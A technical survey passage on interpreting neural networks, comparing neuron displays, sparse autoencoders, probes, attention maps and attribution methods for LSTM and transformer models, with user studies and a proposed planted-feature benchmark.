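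Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by how well the probe that produced it does on the top-ranked ones, but a good probe can score well even with a bad ranking. Antverg and Belinkov tried each probe with each ranking and found that the Gaussian probe sometimes did better on random neurons, or even on the lowest-ranked ones, than the linear probe did on the neurons it ranked highest. The Gaussian probe was also less selective, so some of its success came from memorising words.

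The ranking should also find neurons that the model uses. Ablation worked poorly as a test of this. In most cases, BERT's output didn't change when they set the top 200 to 400 neurons of a layer to zero. Antverg and Belinkov had more success when they shifted the chosen neurons from their average values for one label towards those for another:

$$h'_k = h_k + \alpha_k \big( \bar{h}_k^{\text{new}} - \bar{h}_k^{\text{old}} \big)$$

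Here $\bar{h}_k^{\text{new}}$ and $\bar{h}_k^{\text{old}}$ are neuron $k$'s averages for the two labels, and $\alpha_k$ is larger for neurons higher in the ranking. Ablating the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in an early layer caused errors in 1% of predictions and never produced the right word in the wrong gender. Shifting the same neurons caused errors in 49% of predictions, and in 37% of all predictions the model gave the right word in the wrong gender.

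The two-neuron example suggests why shifting can be more precise. $(h_1, h_2)$ averages $(0, 0)$ when $z = 0$ and $(0.25, 0.25)$ when $z = 1$. Adding 0.25 to both neurons changes $z$ from 0 to 1 and leaves $n$ unchanged, while setting both to zero also erases $n$. However, Antverg and Belinkov used values of $\alpha_k$ up to 8, which may push neurons well outside their usual range.

Their own ranking was usually the most effective for changing the chosen property in these tests, although it had done worse than the others in the probing tests. The neurons that encode a feature overlap with those the model uses for it, but the two sets aren't the same. Ranking neurons by correlation, as Loginova and Neumann's tool does, identifies neurons that encode a feature, but not necessarily those the model uses.

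### Sparse autoencoders and raw neurons

In current research on language models, the main alternative to single neurons is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a vector of neurons as a longer list of values, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original vector from the list. *Position* (2025) explains the difference from an ordinary autoencoder: the list may be longer than the input, but only a few of its entries can be nonzero at a time. In a common version, the new values $u$ and the rebuilt vector $\hat{h}$ are

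$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} u + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |u_k|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises active values. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that neurons are often polysemantic, while the autoencoder's units mostly stand for one thing each and can replace neurons in an analysis.

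A sparse autoencoder with three units could separate the two-neuron mixture. The first unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(2(h_1 + h_2))$, would equal $z$. The other two, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - h_1)$, would indicate whether $n$ is 2 or −2.

With four units, however, training could produce a less useful solution. Researchers often fix the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length 1, and *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does so in a system that answers questions about pictures. The three units above then have an average total activity of 0.88. Four units that each stand for one combination, such as "$z = 1$ and $n = 2$", rebuild the neurons just as exactly with an average of only 0.75. Their penalty is therefore lower, but none of them stands for $z$ alone.

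Arora and colleagues list such splitting among the drawbacks of learned units. Another is that the rebuilt vector never exactly matches the original, so part of the original is left unexplained. The team tested whether raw neurons could do as well on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer.

They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. If $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb form over the wrong one, a circuit's score is

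$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

They measured $m(\text{circuit})$ with every unit outside the circuit fixed at its average value, and $m(\text{nothing})$ with all units fixed. A score of 1 means the circuit preserves the whole preference. They also fixed the circuit itself and checked that the preference disappeared.

Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, making them as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoders. This result depended on using the neurons inside the transformer's multilayer perceptrons, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller than the perceptrons' outputs did. Arora and colleagues suggest that the inner neurons form a privileged basis because each passes through its own nonlinear function, whereas the outputs are mixtures of them. By the same reasoning, an LSTM's neurons should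 be good units of analysis, since the gates and $\tanh$ act on each one separately.

Lakretz and colleagues' count of two agreement neurons in an LSTM and Arora and colleagues' count of 200 in Llama measure different things, so Llama does not necessarily need a hundred times as many neurons for agreement. The two LSTM neurons are the ones whose separate removal does the most damage, while the 200 have to preserve the model's preference when everything else is fixed. Arora and colleagues also count the same neuron again at each word position.

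Their second case is question answering. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. When they suppressed the neurons for Texas, the model named capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. But another group of neurons, for the general idea of a state, never changed the top answer on the Dallas question, and this account does not cover most of the 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

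*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the memory of newer recurrent models, mainly Gated DeltaNet. That memory is a matrix, and each word adds a matrix of a simple form to it. The argument from LSTM gates doesn't apply to Gated DeltaNet, because its forget gate is a single number that scales the whole memory. No entry in the matrix has its own gate, so there is less reason to expect individual entries to be meaningful.

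Young's autoencoder learns a set of typical additions, called atoms. To test them, he replaced the model's addition at a word with the most active atom and compared the final output with that of the unaltered model. At 92.4% of the 4,851 positions tested, this kept the output closer to the original than deleting the addition did. A random atom usually did worse than deletion. In one test on a larger model, however, replacement worked no better than chance.

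When Young retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, fewer than 1% of the atoms closely matched across runs. Someone who labels an atom may therefore be unable to find it again in a second autoencoder trained on the same model. A model's neurons stay the same unless the model changes, and some have counterparts in other models. Dalvi and colleagues trained several LSTM translation systems on different data and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another system. Removing the 50 top-ranked neurons lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5.

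## What neuron displays add to attention maps and probes

Displays of individual neurons are mainly useful for coming up with hypotheses. They can reveal a pattern that nobody had thought to label, and they need only values the network already computes. A probe applied at every word usually works better for checking the pattern or following it through a text. Neither method shows that the model uses the pattern. Testing that requires changing the model's states and checking whether its answer changes.

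### One wrong answer

This constructed case, with invented numbers, adds a third sentence to the passage in the running example: "Sandra went to the garden. Daniel went to the garden. Daniel went to the kitchen. Where is Sandra?" The model has a forward LSTM and an attention layer, and its final layer receives only the weighted sum of the passage states. Without the third sentence, the model answered "garden". With it, the model answers "kitchen" with a probability of 0.88, against 0.12 for "garden".

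The equations narrow down the fault before anyone draws a heatmap. A forward LSTM can't revise its earlier states, so the first twelve hidden states are the same as before, and so are their raw attention scores. The six new tokens take a share $\beta$ of the attention, and every old weight shrinks by a factor of $1 - \beta$. If $r$ is the old weighted sum and $r_{\text{new}}$ is the sum that the new tokens would give by themselves, the model now answers from

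$$r' = (1 - \beta)\, r + \beta\, r_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose "garden" leads "kitchen" by 4 points when the final layer receives $r$, and "kitchen" leads by 6 when the layer receives $r_{\text{new}}$. If the new sentence gets a share $\beta$ of the attention, "garden" leads by $4(1 - \beta) - 6\beta = 4 - 10\beta$, so the answer changes to "kitchen" once $\beta$ exceeds 40%. Here $\beta$ is 60%, and "kitchen" leads by 2.

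Leave-one-out would give "kitchen" a high score. If it gives "Sandra" in the question a score of only 0.01, the answer seems not to depend on whom the question is about. The scores don't show whether the LSTM failed to record who went to the kitchen or the attention layer ignored that record. A sensible next step is to test whether the model always answers with the last place mentioned, using a new story such as "Daniel went to the kitchen. Sandra went to the garden. Where is Daniel?" A model that follows this rule would answer "garden".

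The attention map would shade "kitchen" and the full stop after it. In this model, that correctly locates the source of the wrong answer, but it doesn't explain why those states scored so highly. Setting the six new weights to zero and rescaling the others wouldn't explain it either, because doing so restores the old $r$ exactly and therefore always brings back "garden". Asking "Where is Daniel?" and comparing the two maps would be more informative. If the weights hardly change, the attention layer isn't using the name.

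A probe can distinguish between the two possible faults. The researcher trains it on other stories to predict, from the hidden state, whom the current sentence is about. If it correctly predicts "Daniel" at "kitchen", the LSTM recorded the name, and the fault is probably in how the attention layer compares the states with the question. If it can't, the LSTM may have lost the name or stored it in a form that the probe can't read. But the researcher had to suspect that the name was involved before training the probe. The researcher could next use the probe to shift the state at "kitchen" from Daniel towards Sandra and see whether the attention weight on "kitchen" changes.

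With 64 neurons, a heatmap of the passage has 1,152 cells. Suppose one row is red throughout the first sentence and blue from the first "Daniel" to the end. This suggests that the neuron records whom the sentence is about, and finding it required no labels. However, a neuron that separates the first sentence from later ones would produce the same row, because Sandra appears only in the first. Plotting the neuron on stories in which Daniel moves first would help distinguish the two explanations. If the row is still red for Sandra and blue for Daniel, the next step is to set the neuron to its "Sandra" value at "kitchen" and check the attention weight, as with the probe.

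Following the hidden state matters more in a model without attention that reads the question first and answers from its last hidden state. Such a model has to carry Sandra's location, "garden", through both sentences about Daniel, and may overwrite it at "kitchen". There is no attention map to check, and a leave-one-out score for "kitchen" would not show whether the model overwrote "garden" or never stored it.

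| | Attribution | Attention map | Probe | Neuron display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Extra runs of the model, or gradients | An attention layer | Labelled texts and a training run | Access to the hidden or cell states |
| What comes out | A score for each input word | A weight for each position | A prediction of one chosen property | A value for each neuron at each word |
| Follows the state from word to word | No, except for cell decomposition | No | Yes, if applied at every word | Yes |
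| Tests cause | Leave-one-out does for input words; gradients only estimate the effect | Only if someone changes the weights | Only if someone uses the probe to change the states | Only if someone ablates or shifts the neuron |
| Effect of adding neurons | Output stays the same size | Output stays the same size | Output stays the same size, but the probe can memorise more | Output grows in proportion |

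### Unlabelled patterns and their timing

The best argument for neuron displays is that they can suggest features nobody thought to label. Few researchers would have trained a probe to predict the distance to the next line break before Karpathy and colleagues found a cell that seemed to track it.

In one case study by Strobelt and colleagues, a researcher used LSTMVis to examine a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. He noticed that one layer used very few of its neurons, and that another showed artefacts from a poorly aligned convolutional layer. A probe for a biological property would not have revealed either fault. These findings helped him plan later experiments, although Strobelt and colleagues don't report whether the network improved.

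Like neuron displays, grouping similar hidden states can reveal unlabelled patterns. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that records the hidden state after every word of the training texts, compresses these vectors and sorts them into clusters, 40 for each model in the paper's user study. Each cluster becomes a node in a diagram, and arrows show how often the network moves from one to another. The user can click on a node to see the words and phrases that often lead to it. In a model that detects toxic comments, one node was associated with "stupid" and "idiot".

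Clusters depend on the whole vector, so they can capture a pattern that no single neuron shows. They can also miss a pattern, because clustering finds large differences between states, which may not be the ones that matter. An algorithm sorting the four states of the two-neuron example into two clusters would separate them by the unrelated quantity $n$, which moves the states much further apart than Sandra's location does. Wang and colleagues checked how much their clusters lose by comparing predictions from the diagram with those of the original network. The two agreed on 99%, 97% and 85% of the test texts in three tasks, so the clusters lost a fair amount in the third task.

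Probes can also identify single neurons, so they overlap with neuron displays. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) includes probes among its methods for ranking neurons, but probes still require labels.

Another claimed advantage is that a display shows when information enters and leaves the state. A rise at "Sandra" is good evidence that this neuron responds to something at that word. A fall at "Daniel" is weaker evidence that the information has gone, because other neurons may still hold it. Given Giulianelli and colleagues' results, a probe trained on all the neurons at that part of the text is a better test of whether it has gone.

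Wang and colleagues use a simpler method that needs no new labels or classifier. They run the network's output layer after every word and colour the word by the resulting prediction. In one example, the prediction for a toxic comment turned negative at "ugly head" and positive again at "quarters". In the training data, "quarters" appeared in 27 positive comments and only one negative comment, which suggests that the network had learned to associate the word with harmless comments.

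Researchers could display a running answer in the same way for a question-answering model that reads the question first and answers from its last state. If the display showed "garden" up to the last "the" and "kitchen" afterwards, they would know where the answer changed without looking at any neurons. In the attention model, they can pass each hidden state to the final layer as though it had received all the attention. Both displays show only what the final layer would answer at that point, so they can't show stored facts that don't yet affect the output.

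Unlike attention maps, neuron displays also work on models without an attention layer. Attribution, probes and clustering don't need such a layer either.

### Studies with users

Few researchers have tested whether displays help anyone, and Belinkov and Glass describe human evaluations of visualisations as exceptions. In the largest relevant study of a recurrent network's internal states, Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeer with 28 graduate students, all with some experience of machine learning.

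Half of the students used DeepSeer, and the other half used LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. Each student examined either a network that detected insincere questions on Quora or one that sorted news articles by topic. They had 30 minutes to describe the network's behaviour and suggest improvements, then 10 minutes to explain five of its errors.

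| Result | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights about the model, whole group | 53 | 21 |
| Reasonable explanations of the five errors, average per student | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly blamed for errors, average per student | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed for errors, average per student | 0.9 | 3.5 |

The two groups took about the same time, although students found DeepSeer more mentally demanding than LIME (median ratings of 5 and 4 out of 7). Some DeepSeer users, but no LIME users, described how an error developed. One noticed that "football" led the network to predict sports, but that it switched at "UK" to a state for world news and stayed there.

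These differences are large, but part of DeepSeer's advantage may come from the scoring. Wang and colleagues diagnosed the errors by inspecting hidden states and training data, then counted an explanation as reasonable if it matched their diagnosis. DeepSeer showed its users groups of hidden states, which LIME users couldn't see.

The study also provides little evidence about single neurons, because DeepSeer doesn't display them. DeepSeer combines clusters, running predictions, common text patterns and a search function, and the experiment can't show which of these helped. All 14 users found the running predictions useful, compared with 11 for the state diagram. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare DeepSeer with LSTMVis and RNNVis, but couldn't run either on their models because both tools rely on outdated software. The models in the study were GRUs that classify texts, so the results may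 not apply to LSTMs that answer questions.

The evidence for LSTMVis consists of case studies and usage records, with no controlled test. Its website had about 19,500 page views in 300 days, but only about 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those looked only at the datasets from the introductory video. Around 400 programmers had marked the code as a favourite and more than 95 had copied it. This is a sign of reasonable interest, as Strobelt and colleagues say, but it doesn't show that the tool led anyone to a correct explanation.

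LSTMVis targets people who build or train networks and leaves support for people who only use them to future work. This matters for question answering, where the typical user wants to know whether to believe an answer.

#### Judging whether an answer is correct

*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested this with more than 500 crowd workers. Each worker saw or heard answers to 40 questions and accepted or rejected each one. The system was right about half the time. Workers earned 15 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

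| What the worker got with the answer | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, spoken | 57.2 |
| The system's confidence, spoken | 68.1 |
| One sentence of evidence, spoken | 75.6 |
| A whole passage of evidence, spoken | 70.4 |
| One sentence of evidence, on screen | 74.7 |
| A whole passage of evidence, on screen | 77.6 |

All the versions with evidence also gave the system's confidence, so the improvement over 68.1% comes from the text. Even with the whole passage on screen, workers accepted 30% of the wrong answers. In a typical case, the system was asked who the patron saint of adoptive parents is and named Saint Anthony of Padua. Its evidence was that he was a Portuguese priest and a Franciscan friar, which is true but doesn't answer the question. González and colleagues attribute 60 to 65% of the errors to plausible explanations like this one.

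They suggest that evidence helps because it tells people something they didn't know, whereas highlighting in a sentiment task only marks words the reader can already see. If that is right, a neuron heatmap would probably do little to help someone judge an answer, because it presents no new facts about the question and reading it takes some knowledge of the network.

Other studies of explanations have had mixed results. In *Answering Count Questions with Structured Answers from Text* (2022), 500 people judged answers to "how many" questions, and every kind of explanation made their judgements more precise, especially for wrong answers. *QED* (2020) describes a study of highlighting that links phrases in the question and passage that refer to the same thing, but González and colleagues call the improvement marginal. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024),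 errors in the explanations affected most user ratings, but not ratings of whether the response was correct.

Asking people which display they like is a poor substitute for such tests. In González and colleagues' study, at least 80% of workers found the system's responses helpful in every version with confidence or evidence. Most of these versions got similar ratings, although people did better with some versions than with others. The same caution applies to the 99% preference for the Diversity LSTM's attention maps and to *Interactive Attention Model Explorer for Natural Language Processing Tasks with Unbalanced Data*, in which Dong, Wu and colleagues asked 61 students to rate four ways of drawing a SQuAD model's attention. The students rated the researchers' own design the most readable, at 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.39 for the runner-up. They were also asked how well the visual cues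 mimic the model's judgement, which they had no way of knowing.

#### The closest thing to a direct comparison

No published study appears to apply attribution, attention maps, probes and neuron displays to the same LSTM question-answering model. *Attention is not not Explanation* tested LSTMs only on classification and left question answering to future work. Loginova and Neumann displayed attention and neurons and planned to add saliency heatmaps, but they didn't compare the methods.

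*Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text* (Sydorova, Poerner and Roth, 2019) comes closest. The model fills in a blank by attending three times over a set of facts. Some facts come from a database, and others are sentences that a bidirectional LSTM encodes as vectors. Sydorova and colleagues compared the model's attention weights with LIME and with leave-one-out, which here removes one fact at a time.

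To get a known answer to compare with, they added fake facts to each question. They took these from an unrelated question and changed the names to match, which produced sentences such as "eBay is the largest marketplace in the Disney." They kept only cases where the model answered correctly with the mixture but not with the fake facts alone. A method passed if the fact it ranked highest was a real one:

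| Method | Real fact ranked first (%) | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 97 | 0.524 |
| LIME | 85 | 0.476 |
| Attention, average of three rounds | 78 | 0.386 |
| Random choice | 55 | – |

The human score comes from a second experiment with 25 people. They saw the five highest-ranked facts for each of two models that had given the same answer, and chose the list that explained it better. One model was much more accurate, with an F1 of 40 against 23. A score above 0.5 means that people tended to choose the more accurate model's list.

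When shown attention-based explanations, people more often favoured the worse model. Leave-one-out scored highest, but its 0.524 is barely above the middle of the scale, and its lead over LIME was not statistically significant. People answered "difficult to say" in 73% of the leave-one-out comparisons, often because both models had the same five facts. The first experiment is stronger evidence that leave-one-out was better than attention at identifying the facts this model used. It doesn't show how the LSTM encoded those facts, and Sydorova and colleagues tested neither probes nor neurons.

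### Descriptions written by language models

The number of neurons is a smaller obstacle if a machine can examine them. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older transformer. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 read five passages on which a neuron was highly active and wrote a short description. It then used only the description to predict the neuron's activity at each word of new text, on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activity. Only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more.

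The procedure needs only texts and activations, so it should work on an LSTM too. A neuron that holds information across several words would be a good test. The first neuron in the LSTMVis example has values of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.0 for "Sandra went to the garden." The highest value is at "Sandra", so GPT-4 might describe it as a neuron for people's names. If it predicted 10 at "Sandra" and 0 elsewhere, the score would be 0.47. With the description "the text has named a person but not yet the place", it would predict 10 at the first four tokens and 0 at the last two, and the score would be 0.97. Because every token is scored, and not just the most active one, a description gets a higher score if it includes how long the neuron stays active.

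Researchers still use this score. *NeuronScope* (2026) applies it to descriptions of polysemantic neurons, using held-out texts. But *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) notes that the field has not agreed on how to score descriptions and papers often choose a measure without justifying it.

The scores also depend on factors other than the descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the procedure account for most of the variation in scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports shortcuts in the evaluation data and uses a control in which the scoring model gets a blank description. If the model still predicts the activity well, a high score is weak evidence that the description is accurate. When that paper's scorer rated identical texts twice, fewer than 10% of the values matched exactly, but the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.995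 or higher, so random variation in the scorer is not the main concern.

A high correlation doesn't show how the neuron affects the output. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that Bills and colleagues checked their scores against ablations and found the scores a reasonable substitute. A survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), describes interventions as the most rigorous test. The evaluator activates the neuron artificially and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts. *ADAG* (2026) generates separate descriptions of the text that activates a neuron and the words that the neuron makes more or less likely.

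That second description would be especially useful for explaining the wrong answer "kitchen". "Active when the sentence is about Daniel" describes what the neuron responds to, while "raises the score of the last place mentioned" gives a possible cause of the error, which a researcher can test by changing the neuron.

### An experiment with planted features

A fair comparison of the methods needs a network whose important features are known in advance. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) does this for attribution. It adds artificial words to texts so that they determine the correct label, trains a classifier, and checks how many of the highest-scoring words belong to the planted rule. On film reviews, the results for an LSTM were:

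| What determines the label | Random scores | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A word in a particular context | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| The order of two words | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A score of 1 means that the method found only planted words. Both methods find a single word perfectly, but neither is better on all the harder rules. Researchers could extend this design to all four methods and to question answering.

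The organisers would generate stories like those in bAbI and plant several kinds of feature. In some stories, the opening word "Yesterday" could mean that the correct answer is where the person started, so the network has to store the word until the end. Another rule could depend on whether the number of sentences is odd, which no single word reveals. The stories should also contain decoys, such as a day of the week that has no effect on the answer, to catch teams that report information the network stores but doesn't use.

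Before anyone analyses a network, the organisers would have to confirm that it learned the rules. They could add "Yesterday" to new stories and check that the answers change as they should. They could train some networks with an extra loss term that ties a feature to one neuron, and train the others without it, so that the feature could be spread over many neurons. Using only one kind of network might favour neuron displays or probes.

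Each team would then get the same networks, the same amount of time and one method. Besides the four methods in the comparison table, one team should use clustered states and another running answers. None of the teams would know what the organisers had planted. The probing team would have to think of its own labels, since giving it the list would remove the difficulty that neuron displays should overcome. Every team would report which features the network uses, where in the text it stores them, and how altering them would change the answers.

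The organisers would check these claims by ablation. Setting neurons to zero can mislead, as in the two-neuron example, so they should also shift each neuron from its average for one value of the feature to its average for the other, as Antverg and Belinkov did. A claim would count as correct only if the answers changed as the team had predicted, and changed more than after an equally large shift in a random direction.

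Suppose the organisers planted eight features that the network uses. The neuron team makes 20 claims and gets six right, while the probing team makes six claims and gets five right. The neuron team finds more of the features, but 70% of its claims are false, compared with 17% of the probing team's. This result would support using neuron displays to find candidates and probes to check them. If the team using clustered states found the same six features with fewer false claims, there would be little reason to look at single neurons first.

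Some teams should also receive heatmaps from an untrained network without being told that it is untrained. The number of features they report would show how readily people see patterns in coloured cells.

The experiment could start without human teams. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) judges attribution methods by whether a second network learns to predict the first network's outputs better with their scores than without explanations. Attention and integrated gradients both helped on sentiment analysis, even when the second network was a bidirectional LSTM without attention. A similar test could measure whether descriptions of neurons help to predict a question-answering model's mistakes. This test would be easier to repeat than one with human teams, but finding out whether a display leads someone to a feature that nobody had listed would still require human participants.
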